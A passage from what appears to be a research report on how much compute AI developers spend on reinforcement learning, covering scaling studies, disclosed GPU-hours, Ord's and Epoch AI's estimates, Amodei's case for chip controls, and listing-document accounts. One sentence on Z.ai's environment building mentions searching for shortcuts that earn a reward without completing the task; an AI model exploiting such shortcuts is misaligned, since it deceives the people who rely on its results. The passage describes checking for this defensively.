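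*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied both the size of the base model and the amount of pretraining, using chess because training many small models on it is affordable. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them to solve chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. The better a model predicted moves in human games before reinforcement learning, the better it solved puzzles afterwards. Models with more pretraining also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on maths text showed the same pattern.

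For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weaker pretrained model. If this holds for much larger models, a developer with few chips should use nearly all its compute for pretraining, and the amount it needs for reinforcement learning will grow faster than its total compute.

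The base model also has to have learned the relevant skills before reinforcement learning begins. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated all the training data with a program so that they could control exactly what the model was trained on. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths.

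The researchers measured how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of 128 attempts was right. Training on problems like those in pretraining improved only the single-attempt rate, so the model became more reliable at what it could already do. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, also improved the 128-attempt rate, by up to 42 points, even on longer problems it had almost never solved. Problems of 17 to 20 operations were too hard for training on them to bring the same benefit.

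In another test, the researchers changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning could carry the skill over to a new setting that made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not to one that made up 0.1% or less.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, an extra stage of ordinary next-token training on text close to the target problems. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. They found that most of the compute should still go to reinforcement learning if the aim is to solve much harder problems, but that a small amount of reinforcement learning is enough for problems near the edge of what the model can do.

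Mid-training saves compute, but it requires worked solutions. The researchers could generate theirs with a program. Solutions to real problems have to come from people, the developer's own models or a teacher model, so a developer that loses its teacher may find mid-training harder to use.

### More attempts or more problems

A developer that has already chosen its model can use extra chips to make more attempts at each problem, include more problems in each training step, or run more steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to find the best way to divide compute among these three, mainly with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters.

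The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget, then leveled off. On easy problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts worked best at the largest budgets, and 2,048 brought no further gain. The best number was lower on hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time. Making very many attempts wasted compute on problems that the model kept failing, so it was better to make fewer attempts and update the model more often. The number of problems per step mattered less, as long as it stayed moderate.

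This result looks different from ScaleRL's finding that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered. But ScaleRL tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem and kept the total number of attempts per step fixed, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested up to 2,048 per problem and let the total grow.

The result matters for chips because a developer can make many attempts at once on separate machines, while each update has to wait for the one before. Extra chips are therefore useful for making more attempts, up to a limit that depends partly on the size of the problem set. The model kept benefiting up to 512 attempts per problem when it had 6,000 problems, but stopped benefiting at 256 when it had only 500. Beyond that, more attempts made it worse on new problems because it fitted itself too closely to the ones it had practised (overfitting).

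Developers can reuse a small set of problems many times. Tan and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model by reducing the number of distinct problems while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Using each problem up to 25 times made little difference, but using each one 100 times led to clear overfitting. A model can also write its own problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trained a model on target theorems and synthetic problems that the system generated, but even with these new problems, the share of targets solved followed a sigmoid with a finite ceiling.

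### Long agent tasks

Much of the newer work is on agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by running code, using websites or operating apps. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of increasing the number of environments (the software settings in which an agent works), tasks, and attempts at each task. The models had 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the tests covered maths with a code tool, software repair, websites and apps.

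Environments helped most and extra attempts least, in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task. The team measured performance as a loss that falls towards a floor as the agent succeeds more often. On its fitted curves for the 8-billion-parameter model in maths and code, a 32-fold increase has these effects:

| What increases 32-fold | Fitted exponent | Fall in the avoidable part of the loss | Tokens generated |
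|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 76% | almost unchanged |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 59% | almost unchanged |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 32% | 32 times as many |

The last column makes these results strong evidence that chips are not the only limit. The team held the amount of training nearly constant when it added environments or tasks, so those gains came from variety alone. Entirely new repositories, apps and sites helped more than new versions of existing ones, where the team could separate the two. Two runs of the same model, with the same number of tokens and FLOP but with the data divided differently, ended up 14 percentage points apart.

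Someone has to build the environments, with a way to check success, or have a model generate them. A strong outside model could help with this even if the developer never trained on its answers. The researchers claim only that the order of the three exponents is general, not their exact values.

More compute is still useful. According to calculations by He and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many attempts per task and a model 1.8 times as large. This plan was up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the common practice of mainly adding attempts.

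*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) offers similar evidence, although it trained agents by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. A formula that included the make-up of the environments predicted the performance of larger runs with an average error of about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the quantity of data.

Larger models also help with agent tasks. In tests on travel planning, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that going from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 points under one type of reward. It concludes that the base model's capacity remains a main bottleneck.

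Training on very long tasks is limited by time as well as compute. *KLong* (2026) reports that a single attempt at its longest tasks can take more than 12 hours, which makes ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole task infeasible. If each update had to wait 12 hours for its attempts to finish, 1,000 updates would take 500 days, however many chips the developer had. *KLong* therefore starts training with short time limits and raises them in stages. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) trains on short stretches of work and carries a summary from one to the next, which avoids the quadratic growth in compute that comes from lengthening attempts.

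### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

None of these experiments comes close to the scale of the largest commercial models. For those, outsiders have mainly had the charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) uses these charts to compare two ways of using extra compute, either for more reinforcement learning or for inference, where the finished model writes more tokens before it answers.

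OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows how AIME scores rose with inference compute and with reinforcement-learning compute. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement-learning line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that reinforcement-learning compute must grow about 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

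The estimate is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3, the successor to o1, rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which implies about 7,400 times for the same 60-point gain. Small errors in reading the charts greatly change these figures, but both are in the thousands.

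Ord also checked the estimate against the finished models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens, as the estimate predicts. He argues that such gains seemed to need little extra compute only because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the total. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

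Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data are thin. The o1 chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and outsiders don't know the training details. The objection about missing numbers is weaker, because Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) had already reproduced a version from OpenAI with relative compute marked on both axes, which confirms the hundredfold ranges. The objections about the few points and the reliance on one mathematics competition for the training curves still hold.

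Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since o1 and o3. It notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases required, so an estimated 10,000-fold increase in compute could fall to 100-fold. But the comparison comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, and both curves level off. ScaleRL's longest run made about three-quarters of its possible gain within a tenfold increase in compute around the curve's midpoint, and had little left to gain after that.

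OpenAI's scores kept rising over a 10,000-fold range of compute. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI varied more than compute. o3 was a new model, and its developers could change the problems and the algorithm too. If so, Ord's slope describes the combined effect of these changes, and more compute alone might have raised scores less.

Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough tokens, paying for more inference is often cheaper than paying for more training. It adds that reinforcement learning enables some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any number of tokens, and that the price of a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

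By Ord's estimate, a developer with a tenth of a competitor's reinforcement-learning compute could reach the same score by having its model write about three times as many tokens. Each answer would then need about three times the inference compute, which also takes chips. A chip shortage would therefore reduce the number of customers the developer could serve more than it would lower the model's best scores.

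### When more chips would help

These experiments give little direct evidence about frontier developers. Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and even Scout uses only 17 billion per token, against V3's 37 billion. Most of the problems were maths, and most teams measured progress on held-back problems of the same kind as those used in training. A fitted ceiling applies only to a particular model, recipe and set of problems, all of which a developer can change. ScaleRL's run levelling off at 65% is therefore no evidence that reinforcement learning in general stops improving models at 100,000 GPU-hours.

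These experiments suggest that extra chips are most valuable when training is stable, the pass rate on new problems is still rising noticeably with each doubling of compute, and the developer has plenty of varied problems. Extra chips are also valuable to a developer that has had to settle for short attempts, small batches or a small base model, since all of these limit the performance that training can reach.

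The developer needs more problems or environments if the pass rate keeps rising on problems used in training but not on new ones, and a better algorithm if training becomes unstable.

In the remaining case, the base model almost never succeeds, so finding successes by repeated attempts takes a great deal of compute. More pretraining or a larger model would help, but both also require chips. Losing access to a teacher would increase a developer's need for chips most in this case.

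## How much compute released models have spent on reinforcement learning

Scaling experiments can show when more compute would help, but released models better show how much compute developers thought was worth paying for. Few developers publish how much they used for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Nvidia have given GPU-hours or a rental cost. OpenAI and xAI have only compared a run with an earlier one or with pretraining, and for Google there are only outside estimates. According to these figures, the disclosed Chinese budgets roughly doubled during 2025, while at least one American company raised its reinforcement learning compute to the scale of its pretraining.

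### Runs with published hours

DeepSeek's spending is the easiest to follow over time, because V3, R1 and V3.2 all descend from one pretraining run of 2.66 million H800-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 hours for V3's post-training (everything after pretraining), which included distilling reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 series. R1 took 147,000 hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining time. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek published only a percentage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If the comparison is with V3's original pretraining run, the budget was more than 266,000 hours, or about $530,000 at $2 an hour.

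That money paid for more than one run. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then trained the final model on data the specialists generated, and put it through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. The 10% covers all post-training, including the training on the specialists' data, so reinforcement learning alone took somewhat less. The specialists started from the same base checkpoint as the final model, so they count as DeepSeek's own teachers.

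*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full reinforcement learning run for M1, a model with 45.9 billion active parameters, took three weeks on 512 H800s, which would have cost $534,700 to rent. That is about 260,000 GPU-hours, 2.6 times as many as R1-Zero's run used.

The price does not include the training that came before reinforcement learning. MiniMax first continued pretraining an older model on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and reasoning-related text. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, this would have taken around 1.7 million H800-hours, six times as many as the reinforcement learning. MiniMax then trained the model on long worked solutions. MiniMax does not say where the solutions came from when it describes this stage, so it is unclear whether M1 had an outside teacher.

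Nvidia first trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. Ultra's reinforcement learning still took 140,000 H100-hours, almost the same as R1's total on chips with the same peak speed. But Ultra uses all of its 253 billion parameters for every token, so each token takes about seven times as much computation as in R1. With the same chip-hours and utilisation, Nvidia could train on only about a seventh as much text.

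Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GPU hours amount to about 10²³ FLOP, assuming 30% utilisation. If utilisation were about 5%, as DeepSeek seems to have achieved with R1-Zero, the total would be 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Either figure is under 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to pretrain the original Llama model.

### Shares and multiples

The largest American companies have published only relative figures. OpenAI's chart shows o3 with ten times the training compute of o1. Epoch AI argues that the chart must refer to compute for reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 shown could hardly have scored about 25% on AIME with 10,000 times less total compute.

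xAI said when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, with more than ten times as much compute as before. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, went further with Composer 1.5 in February 2026. It said that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base. Neither company gave hours. Cursor's statement also says little about absolute size, because a small base model is easy to exceed.

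*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and that the current figure for Alibaba's Qwen models is around 5%. Kourabi and Patel don't show how they arrived at these numbers.

The table lists the figures in date order. "Outside teacher" means the developer trained the model on another company's outputs before or during its reasoning training.

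| Model | Date | Reinforcement learning | Relative to pretraining | Outside teacher | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | 101,000 H800-hours | 4% of hours | No | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1, all stages | Jan 2025 | 147,000 H800-hours | 5.5% of hours | No | Disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Unknown | Under 5%, all post-training | Unknown | Estimate |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 10 times o1's | Unknown | Unknown | Company chart |
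| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Apr 2025 | 140,000 H100-hours | Under 1% of FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 | Hours disclosed, share estimated |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Apr 2025 | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% of FLOP | o3-mini | Estimate |
| MiniMax-M1 | Jun 2025 | About 260,000 H800-hours | About 15% of the continued pretraining | Unclear | Chips and price disclosed, share estimated |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | Over 10 times the previous run | About equal | Unknown | Company statement |
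| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Under or over 270,000 H800-hours, depending on the imitation's share | Over 10%, all post-training | No, own specialists | Share disclosed, hours derived |
| Qwen | Jan 2026 | Unknown | About 5%, all post-training | Unknown | Estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | Feb 2026 | 20 times the previous version's | Over 100%, all post-training | Unknown | Company statement |
| Gnani-Evon | Oct 2026 | 763 H200-hours | 2% of the continued pretraining | Some synthetic data | Disclosed |

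The shares are not strictly comparable. Reinforcement learning's share of a run's GPU-hours is several times larger than its share of the FLOP, because chips are used less efficiently during reinforcement learning.

### The larger Chinese models of 2026

Chinese developers have since trained much larger base models. For these, the public figures describe the pretraining and the form of the reinforcement learning better than its cost. Parameters and tokens are enough to calculate the pretraining, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token:

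| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (Jul 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (Feb 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning in its own field. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length limits. It then replaced V3.2's final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, so reinforcement learning now takes place mainly in the specialists. In distillation, the final model generates its own attempts and learns from the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to every possible next token.

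If DeepSeek again spent a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining, V4-Pro's post-training would have cost about $1.6 million at V3's prices, three times the minimum for V3.2. The figure is only illustrative, because that share may have changed.

Zhipu AI trained *GLM-5* (2026) with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use, and used distillation from earlier stages to preserve the skills learned in them. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) with a joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments, and trained *Kimi K2.5* (2026) on text and images together.

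Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) is bigger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on the technical report, reports that the model has 104 billion active parameters and that its reinforcement learning on agent tasks used 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can run programs.

The number of sandboxes allows a very rough estimate of K3's reinforcement learning compute. If each sandbox hosted one training attempt of the same length as R1-Zero's, K3 would have made 9.6 times as many attempts as R1-Zero, at 2.8 times the computation per token, and needed 27 times the compute. At the same utilisation, that is 2.7 million H800-hours, or about $5.5 million. Agent tasks usually run much longer than maths problems, which would raise the figure, but Moonshot may have used many of the sandboxes for other purposes,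 such as testing, which would lower it. A budget of several million dollars is still plausible, and would be about ten times the Chinese figures of 2025.

DeepSeek and Moonshot disagree about what open models lacked. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek attributes open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little post-training compute. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open developers had moved fast on reinforcement learning and inference over the previous two years but had barely increased model size. Each company identified the shortage that its own new model addressed. Both could be right if open developers were behind in both post-training compute and model size.

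### Why some budgets stay small

In October 2026 the Indian company Gnani.AI published a detailed account of its compute for a model that reasons in English and eight Indian languages. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, list about 53,000 H200-hours for the released version. Reinforcement learning took 763 of them, or 1.4%. Supervised training on worked examples took 17,205, over 22 times as many. (The list excludes discarded runs and experiments.)

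The run lasted only 40 steps. It started from a model that had already gone through several rounds of supervised training and was strong at competition mathematics, and its scores there changed little during the run. The model has only 3.3 billion active parameters, so each token also took about a tenth of the computation it would in R1.

Much of the apparent gain came from the model learning to put its answers in the required box. Accuracy on 5,000 maths problems rose from 51% to 86%, but it barely changed among boxed answers. Raj and colleagues could reproduce 94% of the gain by changing only how often the model boxed its answers. Teaching a habit like this takes far less compute than finding solutions to problems that the model can't yet solve.

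More training steps would not necessarily have helped, and a developer in this position needs better rewards and problems before it needs more chips. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer, and on one test of reading Indian-language texts the share of answers in English rose from 9% to 92%. In a later experiment, the team had to discard 35% to 49% of the groups of attempts at automatically checked problems because the attempts in a group had either all succeeded or all failed.

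*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) used 750 A100-hours of reinforcement learning to train a model to write research reports, and a shortage of problems also limited this training. Going beyond about one pass through the 9,000 examples did not improve the model further and sometimes made it worse. A longer run helped only with twice as many examples. The total cost was about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier system with similar scores.

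Distillation can further reduce the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini and then ran only 90 steps of reinforcement learning, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. The total was about 46,000 attempts, less than 1% of R1-Zero's. Epoch AI warns that such runs may be a poor guide to the models that advanced the frontier, which had no comparable source of solutions.

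A small number of training problems can also understate the compute used. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 problems in one stage of reinforcement learning for Qwen3, but each had to be new to the model and hard but within its ability (Patel and Kourabi, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*). Finding such problems takes repeated attempts by the model, and the compute figure for the run may not include those attempts.

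For frontier developers, the environments can cost more than all the compute for the smaller runs. Kourabi and Patel report that copies of websites used to train agents often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Two hundred would cost $4 million, over 13 times the $294,000 compute cost of R1's run. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought most Chinese developers were still at an early stage of scaling up reinforcement learning. They expected Chinese suppliers of cheaper environments to speed this up if the developers had enough compute.

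### Epoch AI's forecast

OpenAI increased the compute it used for reasoning training tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that if such jumps continued every three to five months, reasoning training would soon need as much compute as the largest training runs used in total, which was above 10²⁶ FLOP. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought that growth might slow to this rate within a year and that progress in reasoning models might then slow too.

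The date of the meeting point depends on the starting level of compute. Epoch AI used its estimate for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as a rough guide. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP from that level takes 2.2 tenfold increases, or 7 to 11 months. DeepSeek's later disclosures imply that R1-Zero's run used closer to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Starting there would take 3.8 tenfold increases, or 11 to 19 months, which would put the meeting point between April and December 2026. OpenAI has never published its absolute figures, so it may have started from a much higher level.

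xAI's statement about Grok 4 came only two months after the forecast. If it is accurate, one developer had already brought reinforcement learning up to the level of its own pretraining. Cursor's 20-fold increase, just over three months after the first Composer, also fits the predicted pace. OpenAI probably continued to scale up as well. Kourabi and Patel say that it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that post-training alone drove 18 months of progress.

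Other companies scaled up more slowly. Kourabi and Patel believed that Google had increased its post-training for Gemini 3 but still used little compute for it compared with other leading developers. DeepSeek's budget grew at least 1.8-fold in the 11 months from R1 to V3.2. At a rate of tenfold every four months, it would have grown more than 500-fold.

The forecast therefore seems right about how quickly a well-funded developer's reinforcement learning compute could catch up with its pretraining compute, but wrong about the industry as a whole. Its second part, the slowdown to fourfold growth, is harder to check because there is no public series of figures from a single developer after its reinforcement learning reached the frontier.

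Epoch AI also said that a shortage of varied problems or poor results outside maths and coding, among other things, could stop the growth early. American developers pay large sums for environments, which suggests that the shortage was a real obstacle but that money could partly remove it.

### Amodei's argument for chip controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had made a similar forecast in January 2025, a week after R1's release. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that R1 was cheap only because this kind of training was new, whereas many commentators took its low cost as a sign that restricting chips had become pointless.

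His reasoning is based on the scaling curve, where larger training budgets give steadily better models but each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous budget. Budgets for a new method are tiny, so a developer can multiply them cheaply. He wrote that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that any company with a strong pretrained model could afford it. But companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, which few would be able to match.

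Amodei concluded that R1 made export controls more important. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have those chips, and that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting them too. In his view, whether China got the chips would decide whether only the United States and its allies had such systems.

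The conclusion holds only if the forecast is right, chips are hard to replace with better methods or another model's outputs, the controls reduce the supply of chips, and an American lead is desirable. Amodei defends the last point by citing China's authoritarian government and military ambitions. He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

The controls could matter even if the forecast is wrong and reinforcement learning needs little compute, because developers would still need chips for pretraining and for serving customers. The forecast and the case for controls therefore have to be judged separately.

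The American evidence on spending supports Amodei. If Grok 4's pretraining took 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's minimum for the frontier, it would have cost about $160 million at V3's price per operation. Reinforcement learning on the same scale would have cost as much again, or several times more if xAI matched pretraining in FLOP and its utilisation was as low as DeepSeek's. Spending of hundreds of millions of dollars within six months of his essay is therefore plausible, though xAI has not confirmed a sum.

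The Chinese figures through 2025 show no such rise. Reasoning training cost $294,000 for R1 and $534,700 for M1, and V3.2's post-training cost at least about $530,000. Even the speculative estimate for K3, $5.5 million, is far below hundreds of millions of dollars.

Amodei also expected the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models to end quickly, but it had not ended by mid-2026. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 ranked fourth of 580 models on an independent index, with 57.1 points against 59.9 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chinese developers stayed close despite apparently much smaller budgets. Efficiency, distillation and undisclosed spending could each explain part of this.

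### Falling prices

The main objection to Amodei's argument is that better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. A developer that can't afford to match today's best model may be able to a year later. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even speed up China's progress, because a shortage of chips led its engineers to find more efficient methods.

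Chinese developers have reported many such improvements. MiniMax's CISPO algorithm matched a popular alternative in half the training steps, and M1's form of attention lets it generate 100,000 tokens with about a quarter of R1's computation. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token. Moonshot said K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. These gains apply to different things, so they can't simply be multiplied.

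Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $160 million to train today would cost $40 million in a year and $10 million in two. But he argues that companies put the savings into better models instead of spending less. American developers can also use the methods that DeepSeek and MiniMax publish. Efficiency gains therefore help a follower reach a given level of ability, but don't by themselves close the gap with a leader that keeps improving.

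A simple calculation shows how long that gap would last. If the leader and the follower increase their budgets at the same rate and use equally good methods, then

delay in years = log(budget ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute rises with both larger budgets and better methods. If each contributes fourfold growth a year, effective compute grows 16-fold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be 10 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be 20 months behind.

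DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag would correspond to a compute budget only two to four times smaller than the leader's. The public figures suggest a much larger difference, at least for reinforcement learning. Chinese developers may therefore have used their compute better or learned from American models' outputs. The calculation also assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, which is doubtful because problems and environments are in short supply.

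### The ratio between Chinese and American budgets

The one close match in the published hours is between DeepSeek's R1, at 147,000 H800-hours, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, at 140,000 H100-hours. In early 2025, then, a leading Chinese developer and a large American company used about the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, though Nvidia's model was not at the American frontier.

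On the assumptions above, xAI spent about $160 million on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, roughly 300 times the minimum for V3.2. The true ratio could be lower, because DeepSeek said only that it spent more than 10%, or higher, because Grok 4's pretraining may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 is about 30 times the estimated $5.5 million for K3, though K3 came out a year later.

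American companies also differ widely in how much they spend on post-training, so the ratio of their spending to DeepSeek's depends heavily on which company is the benchmark. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's pretraining also took 10²⁶ FLOP, post-training at under 5% of that would have cost less than $8 million, or at most 15 times the minimum for V3.2.

The 300-fold difference in reinforcement learning compute between Grok 4 and V3.2 comes from two factors. Grok 4's assumed pretraining was about 30 times as large as V3's, and xAI spent about ten times as large a share on reinforcement learning. Limited access to chips could directly explain DeepSeek's smaller pretraining. DeepSeek chose the smaller share and could have spent more on reinforcement learning by spending less on something else. That choice may still have been sensible for a developer with few chips, since the best share for reinforcement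 learning in the chess experiments was much lower at small budgets.

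## Company accounts and the compute outside the final training run

The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 and the $534,700 that MiniMax reported for M1 covered only runs that led to a released model. Before such a run, a developer compares algorithms and settings, abandons runs that go wrong, and prepares problems and data. Developers rarely publish what this work costs, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models), had to disclose part of it when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

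### Work before the final run

The longest run in the ScaleRL study used less than a quarter of the project's GPU-hours. Some of the rest went to recipes that became unstable, which the team could discover only by running them. The project existed to run experiments, so a company training a product might need fewer of them, but the company would also have to prepare far more varied problems.

Preparing training problems takes chips as well as people. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes how the company builds environments for long software tasks. AI agents collect patterns from real work and turn them into tasks that would take a senior engineer several days. Other agents try each task to confirm it can be solved. A model then writes the checking program without seeing the correct answer, and Z.ai uses further attempts to find shortcuts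 that would earn the reward without completing the task. The finished checker must accept a correct solution and reject an attempt that does nothing. Z.ai needs thousands of these environments, and people still do a considerable part of the work.

Z.ai generates training data in a similar way. One model writes solutions, another reviews and tests them, and the company keeps the ones that pass. A developer with a teacher model could get some of this data from it, but a developer without one has to generate the data on its own chips, and the price of the final run may not include that work.

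Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggests how much this work can matter. The model has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai spent a month scaling up its environments and reinforcement learning. On the company's own coding test, the share of tasks completed rose by more than 50%. Z.ai presents the comparison as close to a controlled experiment on the scale of post-training. But environments and reinforcement learning grew together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from more chips and how much from better tasks.

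### The share that goes into final runs

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. They took total spending for MiniMax and Z.ai from the listing documents and reused an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024. They listed the models each company had released, shifting the period one quarter later because developers pay for training some months before a release. They then calculated how many GPU-hours each model's FLOP would take on H800 chips and priced them at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The mismatch between their two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning hardly affects the final-run totals, because reinforcement learning was probably a small part of them. M1's run, for example, cost under 2% of what they estimate MiniMax spent on final runs.

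To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing prices and utilisation at random from their assumed ranges. In each repetition, they used the same price and utilisation across all models for a given type of training, so that errors on different models couldn't cancel out.

| Company | Research compute | Share in final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
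| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because chips stand idle more often during experiments. Z.ai's total also leaves out the servers it owns. The least certain figure is the cost of training Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

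The two Chinese totals also look too low for the periods that Denain and Wu give. They date MiniMax's $141 million to the year ending September 2025. But MiniMax's prospectus puts its cloud costs for training at 460.8% of revenue in 2024, which comes to $141 million for that calendar year. For the first nine months of 2025, it puts them at 266.5% of revenue. If sales were spread evenly over the second half of the year, that would be about $145 million, more than Denain and Wu's total for twelve months.

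Z.ai's figure has a similar problem. A broker's note, GF Securities' *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026), puts the company's computing fees at RMB 1.15 billion in the first half of 2025, out of RMB 1.6 billion for all research and development. Subtracting those fees from the $216 million leaves only about RMB 0.4 billion for the second half of 2024. Yet Z.ai spent about RMB 2.2 billion on research and development for all of 2024, based on the growth rate in CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

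If computing took the same share of Z.ai's research budget in 2024, and both companies spent evenly over that year, the totals would be roughly $180 million for MiniMax and $270 million for Z.ai. Final training runs would account for about 18% of MiniMax's total and 10% of Z.ai's. This correction strengthens the main finding that most research compute is used outside final training runs.

### From the price of a run to a research budget

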